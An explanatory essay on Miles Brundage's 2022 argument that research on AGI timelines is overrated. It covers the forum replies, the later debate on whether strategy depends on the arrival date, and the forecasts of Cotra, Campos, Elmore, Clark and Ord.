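# Miles Brundage's 2022 argument that research on AGI timelines might be overrated

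## What Brundage claimed in July 2022

Miles Brundage's *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) is an essay on how much it helps to know when very capable artificial intelligence will arrive. Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 July 2022. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and effort, and by 2022 some of them were putting a lot of effort into the question of when such AI would arrive. Brundage argued that better answers would improve their decisions less than they assumed.

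Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that humans can do. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Properly, it is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of arrival by 2030, by 2050 and so on, and may include some chance that it never happens. People often quote a single year, usually the median, by which they think the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Timeline research includes the surveys, trend extrapolations, models and forecasting exercises that people use to improve these estimates.

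Different authors use different milestones, as the research group Forethought warns in *Broad Timelines*. Some forecasters prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation dramatically. Survey researchers tend to ask about "human-level machine intelligence". In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) defined this for their main sample as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them.

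### The spring and summer of 2022

Brundage was writing after three months in which AI news had come unusually fast. In April OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The newspaper columnist Kevin Roose, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022), described spending hours giving it prompts such as two penguins drinking wine in a Paris bistro. Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and then Imagen, an image generator. In June came Minerva, a Google language model with further training on technical material. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Minerva correctly answered nearly a third of more than two hundred undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other quantitative subjects. That score is modest by today's standards,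 but few people had expected it so soon.

A forecasting contest provides direct evidence of the surprise. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. On one of them, a set of mathematics problems called MATH, the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but the actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). That result was published on 30 June, three days before Brundage's post. The forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark, since progress on a test of robustness to deliberately misleading images was somewhat slower than they had predicted. But on MATH and a broad multiple-choice exam, they had considered scores as high as the actual ones very unlikely.

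Some readers drew drastic conclusions. In April, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, put the chance at over 30% that only three to seven years remained before AI systems became extremely dangerous. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared it with a wider audience in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022). Within days the author apologised and withdrew the call for an alarm, but stood by the probabilities. Commenters on the post were divided. One strongly disputed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and doubted that PaLM's gains in language would carry over to fields where data are sparse. Another, who found the week's progress upsetting, complained that the post contained no plan, and offered to argue for one if somebody could produce it. That complaint is close to Brundage's, because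 the post gave a date and a probability but left it unclear what anyone should do.

The more careful evidence on dates came mainly from two places, surveys of researchers and models of computing power.

Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on when human-level AI or AGI would arrive, the earliest from 1972. They ran their own in late 2019 and published it in June 2022, with usable forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. In aggregate, these researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to a similar survey from 2016 and got 2058. Another survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August and was under way when Brundage posted. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported its aggregate forecast as 2059 in *2022 AI expert survey results*.

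The three surveys differ slightly in definitions and methods, and agreement among experts doesn't prove them right. Still, the headline date had moved by only a year or two over six years of surveys. The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers asked for the year matching a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for the probability at a given year.

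The best-known model came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who posted a *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the method for lay readers. An AI system learns by trial and error, and the cost of training it depends on its size and on how long each attempt at the task takes. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, by a rough conversion between neurons and computer operations, and estimated the cost of training one on the hardest things people do. At the time, this would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra then projected trends in cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms and growing AI company budgets to estimate when the largest affordable training run would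 be large enough. After accounting for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Those figures began to go out of date almost immediately. In 2020, Cotra's median had been about 2050. In August 2022, a month after Brundage's essay, Cotra moved it to around 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Brundage's question was what someone reading such an update should do differently.

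### The thesis and its limits

Brundage's claim was about the marginal value of AGI timeline research, meaning the value of doing more of it. This can be low even when past work was well worth doing, and he thought timeline research was in roughly that position. He called timelines important in absolute terms and thought people should value work on them very highly compared with a random research topic. But he argued that improving them "isn't as useful as it may first appear", because people had already made many of the easy gains.

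Brundage was familiar with the case for studying timelines. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra on a podcast about AI risk, opens with the common view that anyone who wants to shape powerful AI needs to know when it might appear. Someone who expects AGI soon may want to use whatever influence they have now, while someone who expects it late has time to spend years building skills. Timelines can also affect which technical safety research is worth starting and whether a policy that takes decades to produce benefits deserves serious thought. Brundage accepted these arguments "to an extent". He had worked on forecasts himself, planned to keep doing some, and thought others with special knowledge or skills should too.

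Brundage's phrase "low-hanging fruit" is easy to misread as referring to accuracy. On that reading, his claim would look poor in hindsight, because large gains in accuracy were still possible in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and traced most of the error to a single input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computing power go about 30% further each year, but the later figure was nearer 200%. Cotra had said that this part of the model received the least time. Correcting it alone would have brought the forecast close to where opinion stood in 2026. Some of the data that revealed the error did not exist in 2020, but at least one analyst with two more years of evidence correctly guessed that Cotra's figure was too low.

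Brundage thought people had already established AGI within the century as a possibility that serious people could discuss. He saw the remaining work as raising confidence, refining definitions and reconciling the answers that different question wordings produce. These improvements can make a forecast much more accurate without changing its readers' plans.

Brundage thought that people considering betting a career on AGI timelines, or giving the subject a large share of their time and conversation, should first have very good answers to his objections. He did not say that nobody should work on timelines. He found some criticisms of timeline work based on the vagueness of "AGI" plausible, but he thought his own thesis held even if the term was defined very precisely.

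The argument's main limitation is that Brundage, as he admitted, did not know how much effort was going into timeline research. He guessed at least dozens of person-years, and possibly hundreds or thousands. Showing that a field gets too much effort requires knowing roughly how much it gets and how quickly the returns diminish. Brundage argued that returns diminish but did not settle how much effort the field received, so he concluded only that he would not be surprised if there were more investment than optimal.

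### Six reasons

Brundage offered six reasons, of very unequal weight by his own account.

1. Much of the value that timeline work could have had is already in hand, since surveys, books and reports have made AGI this century a credible idea.
2. People who remain unconvinced by all that evidence will not move much for slightly more of it, and good policy does not require that everyone agree.
3. Advance knowledge that a capability is coming is often hard to act on, because much of the useful work has to wait until the system exists and the right people are in the room.
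4. Most of the actions that the situation calls for are the same across any reasonable range of dates.
5. In about a decade of work on AI policy, Brundage had seen few cases where a more confident sense of the dates would have helped much.
6. The EA movement risks its reputation if outsiders see it putting too much into speculation about something so uncertain.

He labelled the fifth reason "most hand-wavy" and the sixth "weakest", though he also described the fifth as perhaps the least compelling of all. He offered the reputational worry only as a tie-breaker for doubtful cases. His argument therefore rests mainly on the first four reasons, which concern two different uses of forecasts. People who already take AGI seriously may want a better forecast to make good decisions, and the points about foresight and about actions that suit any date apply to them. Others may want a forecast to convince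 a sceptical colleague or minister, and for that purpose it matters more how far the existing evidence has already persuaded people and who remains unconvinced.

### What would have changed his mind

Brundage also said what evidence would change his mind. He asked first for several historical cases in which people had sensibly revised their plans because of timeline work, and in which merely knowing that AGI was plausible this century would not have justified the change. A case would count for more if the forecasters had no special expertise. That condition fits the audience, since he had already conceded that specialists should carry on, and the open question was whether an ordinary newcomer would add anything.

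Timeline research could also be worthwhile indirectly, if it strongly helped other work Brundage valued, such as risk assessment or basic safety research, or was a good stepping stone towards it. A more accurate forecast would not meet either condition unless someone showed that it had been useful.

Brundage also asked for realistic examples of policy conclusions that differ substantially between one plausible AGI date and another. He accepted that a world one year from AGI calls for different actions from a world a hundred years away, but he wanted examples within a reasonable range. He suggested, as one such range, that AGI, strictly defined, would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. Most of the 2022 survey respondents could have accepted that. It is harder to reconcile with the fire-alarm post, which gave a 30% chance of AGI in three to seven years, or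 with the views of anyone whose estimate had just dropped sharply. His request therefore depends on a view about timelines, since deciding which dates are reasonable enough to compare requires some estimate of when AGI will arrive.

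## Whether a better forecast would change what to do

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. Early on, people know too little about its effects to choose well, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology is much harder to change. Collingridge's answer was to act in reversible steps and correct them as knowledge accumulates. A supporter of timeline research might instead propose gathering as much information as possible in advance and taking precautions based on it. Brundage saw some merit in that approach, but he thought people could easily overstate it.

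Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and his colleagues at OpenAI were highly confident that language and image models would improve a lot, because they knew what their own company and others were working on. They were right, but by his account this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to analyse each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations, and alert those who had ignored earlier predictions, such as those from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. He thought nobody could have anticipated some of the risks. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would have made only some of this work easier, and he saw no reason why AGI would be radically different.

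This is useful evidence because the forecasts were correct, so poor forecasting can't explain the disappointing result. But it is one participant's account of one episode, in which developers could learn from each system before building the next. Collingridge's reversible steps work only while mistakes can be corrected, and many people on the forum worried about AGI because they doubted that its mistakes could be. The argument also has a gap. Brundage stressed that having an impact requires being in the right place at the right time, but it can take years to become someone a company or ministry invites to important meetings, so anyone who plans to attend needs some idea of when they will happen.

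### Actions that suit any date

The fourth reason carries more of the argument. Brundage listed work that he thought people should push forward as fast as possible, whenever AGI arrives:

- better norms about what AI researchers publish;
- more rigorous assessment and management of the risks of AI systems;
- more dialogue among developers, so that they do not each reinvent the same safety measures;
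- getting competent, well-intentioned people into companies and governments;
- a serious start on regulation;
- basic research on safety and policy.

Brundage thought the right actions were mostly the same whether AGI was near or far, except at extremes such as one year versus a hundred. Several of these actions have more than one justification. For example, a careful risk assessment of a current model can prevent harm now, and it also gives staff practice and sets habits that will shape how they handle the next model. Siméon Campos later disputed Brundage's premise at length.

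His fifth reason is his own experience over a decade in AI policy, including about four years at OpenAI. He seldom needed the extra confidence about dates that surveys and trend projections can realistically provide, which would still leave room for reasonable doubt. He makes an exception for a "message from the future" that persuaded everybody. But his experience partly reflects the strategy he was using it to defend, because someone who has already chosen actions that suit any date will have few occasions to consult a forecast.

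### What a forecast is worth

Decision theorists have a standard measure of how much a forecast helps, called the value of information. It is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after learning something rather than before. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that a funder can pay for only one plan.

| Plan | Payoff if AGI is early | Payoff if AGI is late | Expected payoff |
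|---|---|---|---|
| A: improve today's safety methods | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: train a new generation of researchers | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| C: improve today's methods and train newcomers on the job | 10 | 14 | 12 |

If plans A and B are the only options, a funder who doesn't know the date should choose A, for an expected payoff of 10. A funder who will learn the date first can choose A if AGI is early and get 10, or B if it is late and get 15. Those two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 12.5, and knowing the date is worth 2.5.

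If plan C is also available, a funder who doesn't know the date chooses it and expects 12. Perfect knowledge still gives 12.5, since the funder would switch to B on learning that AGI is late. Adding C reduces the value of knowing the date from 2.5 to 0.5, even though the date is just as uncertain. Brundage did not use these terms, but his fourth reason amounts to the claim that plans like C exist and that people can usually find them.

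Real forecasts are imperfect, which strengthens his case. Suppose a forecast of "early" or "late" is right 80% of the time. If only A and B are available, the funder should follow it, which raises the expected payoff from 10 to 11. If C is also available, the forecast is still informative but adds nothing to the expected payoff, because C is the best choice either way. The funder would need to be about 91% sure of late arrival before B became better.

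The example also shows where to look for counterexamples. One place is decisions with high stakes, since a gain of 0.5 units is trivial if each unit is worth a thousand dollars but very large if each is worth a billion. Another is the many decisions about how much to spend, where the right amount can change a little with every change in the forecast.

### Large sums of money

Carl Shulman made an objection of this kind, and it won the clearest concession in the discussion. He was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile page, *Carl Shulman*. Shulman pointed out that some projects could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruists. If a project's results will be useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, then doubling the probability of AGI by then doubles the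 amount worth spending on the project. If success would be worth $10 billion in that case, a 10% chance of AGI within the decade justifies spending up to $1 billion, and a 20% chance justifies up to $2 billion. A better forecast can therefore change whether the project goes ahead.

Brundage asked for examples, because he suspected that most projects on that scale were attempts to change when AGI arrives rather than bets on a particular date. Shulman named AI companies and research, AI chip production, and American political spending, which together could absorb billions of dollars a year. He added work against biological threats, such as protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, because funders compare these projects with AI projects when deciding where their money does the most good.

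Brundage replied that funding a favoured company might be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he had in mind. He said that if he were rewriting the post, he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample that justified some further work on timelines. He still thought people could exaggerate this sensitivity, because funding a company could make sense on longer timelines too. It might influence norms and public attitudes, and profits from AI short of AGI might replenish the movement's funds. If the idea was a mistake, he thought it was probably because it would intensify competition or speed up AI too much, which would be a problem on any timeline.

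Shulman's second argument applies to much smaller budgets. If a technology will take 30 years to have its effect and the median estimate for AGI is 20 years, AGI is more likely than not to arrive first and either overtake the technology or change the world so much that the technology no longer matters. The technology is therefore worth less than half of what it would be worth otherwise.

A later forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, applied similar reasoning to GiveWell, which recommends charities, mostly in global health. The post's simplest method assumes that transformative AI (TAI) has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not arrived already. Cotra's revised median of 2040 implies an annual chance of 3.8%, and the AI Impacts survey's 2059 implies 1.9%. At these rates, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 31% of its value on Cotra's forecast and 56%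 on the survey's. The post called the constant rate naive, because the chance should be lower in the first few years and higher later. The gap between the two forecasts is still large enough to change which of two charities looks better, if one delivers its benefits much sooner than the other.

In an earlier question-and-answer exchange on the forum, Cotra had said that the difference between 2032 and 2050 was "a big deal" and would affect the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a large funder. The foundation was running projects that might convince it that timelines were much shorter than Cotra's report had estimated. This is close to the kind of example Brundage had asked for, although it concerns grants and not public policy.

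Cotra gave a mixed answer to the separate question of whether anyone could get a better forecast. People may disagree about timelines because one knows more facts about some input, because one has built a more detailed model, or because they give different weight to considerations that nobody can measure. Cotra thought most large, lasting disagreements were about those weights, and that changing one person's mind about them could take long conversations. But Cotra also thought effective altruists put too little effort into correcting facts and improving models, which was easier. The error in Cotra's own figure for algorithmic progress supports that view.

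### Choosing a research project

A technical safety researcher who agreed with much of Brundage's post said that better timelines would still be quite useful for choosing what to work on. If AGI were five years away, the researcher would probably scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. If it were ten years away, they would prioritize conceptual progress that others could scale up later, and if it were twenty, they would focus on building the field by clarifying the problems and mentoring newcomers. The researcher guessed that 25–50% of people working on AI safety were in a similar position.

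On this view, the importance of a revised forecast depends roughly on the ratio between the old and new waits for AGI, not on the difference in years. It can be measured by the change in the natural logarithm of the wait, which is 0.69 between 5 and 10 years but only 0.22 between 20 and 25. When Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, the expected wait as of 2022 fell from 28 years to 18, a change of 0.44. For this researcher, that would be about two-thirds as important as learning that AGI was five years away instead of ten.

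Seven weeks after Brundage's post, johnswentworth (2022) put the threshold much lower in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*. johnswentworth estimated that a team could take the best available idea for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and implement, test and deploy it in about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should be improving their understanding and looking for better ideas. Recruitment and training need a longer horizon, because a brilliant beginner may take three to five years to contribute. Beyond about five years, the advice stays the same, even though AGI in ten years may imply a very different chance of survival from AGI in a hundred.

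The two researchers therefore disagree about whether the difference between 10 years and 20 matters. In the replies to johnswentworth, one commenter explained that someone might think it does because some research, such as defining what it means for a system to be an agent, may pay off only after many years, which would make it a poor choice on a short timeline. johnswentworth replied that useful foundational work usually solves a problem that is holding up many approaches at once, and so produces benefits along the way. If so, there is little reason to avoid ambitious research when time is short. Better AGI forecasts would not settle whether this is true, because it is a claim about how scientific progress happens.

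When AGI is expected may also indicate what kind of system researchers need to prepare for. The safety researcher in Brundage's thread was confident that if AGI came within ten years, it would come from deep learning, the method behind current models, and would do more theoretical work if AGI seemed further off. Daniel Paleka made a similar point to johnswentworth: techniques for interpreting today's networks might fail completely on a different design. johnswentworth agreed that the design mattered, but thought people should investigate it directly, since the design that succeeds determines the date, not the other way round. Adam Jermyn gave the counterexample of humanity permanently losing the ability to make chips. AGI would then come much later, and researchers would have time to discover designs that nobody can build today, so the delay would change which design succeeded first.

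johnswentworth's claim covered research only, and Zach Stein-Perlman warned readers not to stretch it, because people in policy did seem to find timelines relevant to their decisions. When johnswentworth asked which decisions, Steven Byrnes pointed to Shulman's comments on Brundage's post. johnswentworth was unconvinced by one idea associated with them, buying up AI chips or the companies that make them. Manufacturers would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and new companies would enter the market within about five. The purchase would thus buy only a few years, and makes sense only if AGI is roughly that close. That reply limits the range in which the date matters, but within that range it makes the date matter a great deal, since the same purchase could be sensible at four years and a waste of a fortune at fifteen.

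### Choosing a career

Many people on the forum were choosing careers, though most were not directing billions of dollars or running a research agenda. One commenter agreed that Brundage's broad goals were good whenever AGI arrives, but objected that people have to choose specific actions, many of which look worthwhile only on some timelines. The commenter reported saying about once a week that a decision about careers or community-building "all depends on AI timelines". A career in policy tends to have most of its influence late, so it becomes less attractive relative to technical research the sooner AGI is expected. In recruitment, short timelines favour a search for very promising safety researchers, medium ones leave time to build up the field of AI policy, and long ones favour spreading broad concern for future generations.

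This objection shows that the fourth reason is ambiguous between goals and ways of achieving them. "Getting competent people into government" can be a good goal on any timeline, but the best way to do it in three years (persuading experienced officials to move) differs from the best way to do it in twenty (encouraging students to join). Brundage's list consists mostly of goals, and his claim is much easier to defend for goals than for a particular person's choices about how to pursue them.

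Another commenter named some plans that look much less appealing if AGI is under ten years away, such as community-building aimed at high-school students and spending years on credentials in an unrelated field. The commenter suspected that timelines were overrated compared with less studied questions, such as how AI might take over, but still wanted more people to think about timelines because so many career decisions depend on them.

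In a separate discussion on the forum, one writer argued that timelines matter little even to the decision to do a PhD, which takes years and whose benefits come mostly afterwards. The writer thought that personal fit, meaning how well a PhD suits the particular person, can change the value of the options far more than different dates do. A critic agreed about fit, and that nobody should plan around a single year, but thought that as estimates shortened the community as a whole probably needed fewer PhDs. One could describe that as raising the standard of fit that justifies starting one. The writer replied that the two disagreed mainly about whether it was sensible to decide centrally how many people should take each path.

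Both can be right. If the standard for doing a PhD rises, only people near it need to reconsider, and for them the date could be decisive. Cotra had taken a similar middle position. She accepted that the difference between 2032 and 2050 might have a surprisingly small effect on many people's careers, but expected many others, especially those starting out, to change course substantially.

### Commenters who agreed with Brundage

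Much of the thread agreed with Brundage, and one commenter went further and said that just about all timeline work so far had been unhelpful and should not have been a priority. This commenter did think it mattered whether the chance of AGI by 2100 was 1% or at least 10%, because 10% was enough to make AI safety a top or near-top priority. Whether the chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds mattered much less. Another commenter asked about a 50% chance by 2027 compared with a 50% chance by 2050. That comparison is harder for anyone who dismisses timeline work, because counting from 2022, the first date leaves five years and the second leaves 28.

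The commenter who went further than Brundage about timelines also doubted that several of the actions Brundage recommended were good at all. They thought that better communication among developers would achieve little while nobody knew how to align an AGI, that regulation was plausibly a bad idea, and that most efforts to place well-meaning people in important AI companies had probably done net harm. They thought the priority was to find people who might solve the technical problem.

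An action can be insensitive to timelines because it is bad on all of them. In the example, this commenter would dispute the payoffs of plan C, and a better forecast would not resolve that dispute. So the objection doesn't weaken Brundage's doubts about the value of forecasts, but it undermines his advice that people "just do reasonable stuff", which assumes they can agree on what is reasonable.

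Brundage conceded that he should have separated his own view, that the actions were good and mostly did not depend on when AGI would arrive, from the claim that all reasonable observers would agree they were good. He did not mean to make the second claim. He defended the actions by their effects on existing systems. Companies were already sharing useful lessons about releasing language models, and governments had reason to intervene against large-scale misuse whether or not AGI was coming. He also expected careful habits to carry over if the same organisations went on to build AGI. The commenter asked him to make clear when he was discussing AI that might cause humanity to lose control of its future and when he meant other AI.

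A commenter who had worked in machine learning since the late 1980s agreed with Brundage for almost the opposite reason, that AGI was distracting people from less general systems. In the 1980s, researchers excited by a new way to train neural networks had vaguely expected AGI by about 2020. The commenter said it still seemed 15 to 30 years away, as it had since the 1950s. Meanwhile, much narrower AI might let drone swarms assassinate heads of state, let software hack financial markets, or make fake videos so convincing that soldiers could not trust orders from their own commanders. The commenter wanted timelines for those capabilities instead. Brundage's experience at OpenAI is a reason for caution about that proposal too. He and his colleagues had correctly foreseen progress in particular capabilities, but found that this foresight helped them only a little.

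## Later attempts to show which plans depend on the date

Around December 2022, Siméon Campos published a reply to Brundage on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Amber Dawn Ace drafted from his ideas. Campos agreed with much of Brundage's post but rejected the claim that the right actions are mostly the same whenever AGI arrives. He thought a difference of more than a couple of years should change what people do, especially in AI governance. He compared AGI arriving before about 2030 with AGI arriving later. The comparison is close to what Brundage had asked for, because the policy advice differs between two plausible dates.

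Campos argued that if AGI comes before 2030, one of fewer than 15 companies will probably build it, because a newcomer could not catch up on their accumulated know-how in time. Outsiders can try to persuade that many companies one by one. Governments are slower, and he thought that winning enough public support for strong US action would probably take more than seven years. He also argued that funders should accept more risk if timelines are short. If an important new organisation has good but not ideal founders, a funder with plenty of time can wait two years for better ones, but on a short timeline it should probably go ahead.

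If AGI comes later, more companies will be competing, along with some governments, and China is more likely to lead. Slow investments such as community building also have time to grow, because a good community builder recruits others.

| More promising if AGI comes before 2030 | Confidence | More promising if it comes later | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on how AI companies govern themselves | 75% | General community building | 90% |
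| Recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people | 80% | Building an AI safety community in China | 80% |
| Tolerating more risk | 75% | Working with national governments | 65% |

The 90% for community building is Campos's confidence that it is more promising if AGI arrives after 2030 than if it arrives before, not the chance that it will succeed. One commenter objected that this leaves out the size of the difference, which somebody setting a budget needs to know. The table also doesn't establish that the choice of strategy depends on the date, because a strategy can be more promising after 2030 and still be the best one available before then. Campos answered that talent is limited, so people have to trade the strategies off against each other, but he did not rank them within each period.

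### Medians and distributions

Another commenter objected to the idea of "having" a ten-year timeline. They argued that people should hold a probability distribution, and that moving its median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. They were particularly worried about risky plans that look good only to someone who is overconfident about the date.

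The objection is right when AGI is far off. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, moving the median from 20 years away to 18 raises the chance of arrival within ten years from 29% to 32%. But moving it from four years away to two raises the chance of arrival within three years from 41% to 65%. The objection was therefore stronger in 2022 than it is for someone who now expects AGI very soon.

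Campos agreed that the movement as a whole should plan over a distribution of timelines, and he wanted funders to keep some money on long timelines even though his own were fairly short. But he thought planning this way was too demanding for individuals and single organisations, and that they should instead aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year. He also defended his advice on risk, because he thought funders and people in AI governance were more cautious than short timelines justified.

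### Campos's assumptions four years later

Campos's predictions were conditional on AGI arriving before 2030, so nobody can score them fully yet, but later events bear on several of them. He was 85% confident that the builder would be an organisation already trying in 2022. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (November 2026), Häggström saw signs that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both existed in 2022, were close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Campos did less well at picking the leaders. He ranked OpenAI and DeepMind first and recently founded labs last, and did not name Anthropic.

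He also estimated a 60% chance that the supply of computing power would stay concentrated in a few companies. In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor described a similar situation in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, writing that the leading projects were still Western and that the United States still controlled the hardware supply chains.

The record on governments is harder to read. Campos put a 70% probability on national policy having no strong positive effect before 2030. A commenter replied that governments would surely regulate anything so powerful, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Campos had allowed that the EU might do something ambitious, but he doubted that the United States would copy it. His view still has support among people who expect AGI very soon. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic,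 2026) recommended pressing AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobbying the state of California, and turning to the federal government only after a major new incident. These recommendations reflect one advocate's judgement of what is feasible and don't measure what policy has achieved.

Campos also suggested, with 60% confidence, that people avoid publicising AGI risk, because governments might learn how powerful AGI would be and join the race. He meant this to apply only while governments knew little about AGI. ChatGPT had just come out, and he thought it plausible that new systems would make almost everyone who mattered aware of AGI during 2023.

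### Plans that do not follow the forecast

Holly Elmore drew nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty about dates. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most powerful AI models. In April 2025 she argued that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small change in the forecasts disturbs it. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and finding something worse. They were treating the median as a deadline after which nothing would matter. But a project can do good in every year before AGI arrives, and half the probability lies beyond the median.

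Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, illustrate Elmore's point. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Someone who revised a five-year project after each update would have lengthened it, shortened it and then left it unchanged within nine months.

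Commenters replied with examples of decisions that do depend on timelines. If the current US administration, or people it governs, will make the most important choices about AI, somebody who wants to influence party politics should probably specialise in Republicans, whereas on longer timelines Democrats have roughly even odds of holding the presidency. Philanthropists have weaker reasons to save their money for later if the key decisions are only a few years away. Technical safety research on today's models is more useful if the decisive models resemble them. Elmore thought that people know too little to plan around such details, but conceded that choosing a career was one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

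Elmore's own plan may also depend on timing. One commenter asked about Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time the push was too clever, and that a movement gains influence by using the influence it has. If she is right, pause advocates can ignore the date, but that depends on how political influence works as well as on how uncertain the forecasts are.

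The most useful suggestion in the thread was about how precise timelines need to be. One commenter thought that whether AGI is 2, 5 or 20 years away matters for decisions, but that much finer distinctions often don't. Another said that timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans, but that nobody should change plans from month to month.

### When robust plans are too weak

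A plan can be sensible on every date and still be inadequate for the nearest one. In March 2025 Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, applied this worry to his own work. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had so far advocated what he called "no regret" actions:

- independent testing and measurement of AI systems;
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy;
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation;
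- better security at the leading AI companies.

He thought all of these would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he was increasingly worried that it might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case he thought they would almost certainly not be enough.

The alternatives Clark considered would be damaging mistakes if AI took longer. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made their employees miserable, but this would slow them down and they might later abandon it. Governments could require independent testing before release, which was voluntary at the time, but this could provoke a backlash like the one in California over SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Campaigners could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention, but if the harms did not appear, people would take later warnings less seriously. Clark did not say which of these steps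 he would take.

Security and testing appear on both of his lists, mild on the first and drastic on the second. So the goal can stay the same while the date determines how much is worth sacrificing to reach it. Brundage's recommended actions, which include "a serious start on regulation", leave that question open. In the earlier value-of-information example, plan C did well for both dates, but Clark worried that the real policies like it would do badly if AI came early.

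### Planning over the whole range

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the kind of distribution the commenter had asked for. He forecast "transformative AI", which he loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord thought that this range should still guide people's plans. He argued that governments and universities should hedge against an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. But people already working on AI risk might be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, building a movement or writing a book. Ord estimated that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time. Even if the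 book would be worth nothing in that case, it would keep about 80% of its expected value. Ord had once decided that there was no time to write another book, but he later thought that he had given this argument too much weight.

The 80% depends on the length of the project and the forecast. Under Ord's own median forecast, a project that needs twelve years would keep only about half its value. He also pointed out that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Overall, he guessed that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take timelines into account.

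Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the distribution should be wide but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His main argument was that a given effort makes more difference if timelines are short, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risk is higher, and the world will have changed less, which makes it easier to prepare for. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AGI came late than work aimed at long timelines would be if AGI came early. One reply disputed that work aimed at short timelines does little harm if AGI is far off, because companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility of early AGI to justify advancing the technology.

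MacAskill and Taylor had already questioned the leverage argument in their Forethought note. In their account, work to prevent AI takeover is worth the reduction in that risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Work to improve that future is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. The usual case for focusing on short timelines covers only how much people can reduce the risk, not how good the future would then be.

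Each of them estimated the missing quantity for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering enough people with good values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection and cooperation.

| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
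|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

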